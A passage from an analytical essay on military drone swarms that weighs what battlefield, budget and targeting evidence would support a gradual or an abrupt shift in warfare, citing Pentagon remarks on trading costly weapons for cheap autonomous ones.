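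The gradual view would also be hard to defend if an army went from coordinated groups of three drones to groups of several hundred within a year or so and used them regularly in combat. The same would be true if one side's swarms kept defeating a well-equipped enemy for many months while the enemy looked for a way to counter them.

A change in which weapons armies give up would be weaker evidence. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, on trading "exquisite weapons" for cheap autonomous ones. Michael was talking about what to do if Congress withheld the money, so even cancelling a class of warships to pay for drones might reflect a tight budget as much as conviction about a new way of fighting.

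The argument that swarming will bring abrupt change would be weaker if an army used a true distributed swarm and it did no better than a planned salvo of the same size, or if the enemy found a cheap defence within weeks. If general AI improved rapidly for years but coordinated groups grew no larger, that would suggest that Bates and Quick are right about the importance of radios and shared data, and that people who expect AI alone to produce swarms are wrong. If officers kept approving individual targets in fast, heavy attacks without losing more battles than their enemies, the point at which individual approval becomes a disadvantage would be further away than Bondar and Mande think.

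Larger budgets and bigger salvos fit both views, so neither side should count them as evidence. The most useful figures would be the number of missions by group size and the share of strikes in which software picked the target, but no army appears to publish either.
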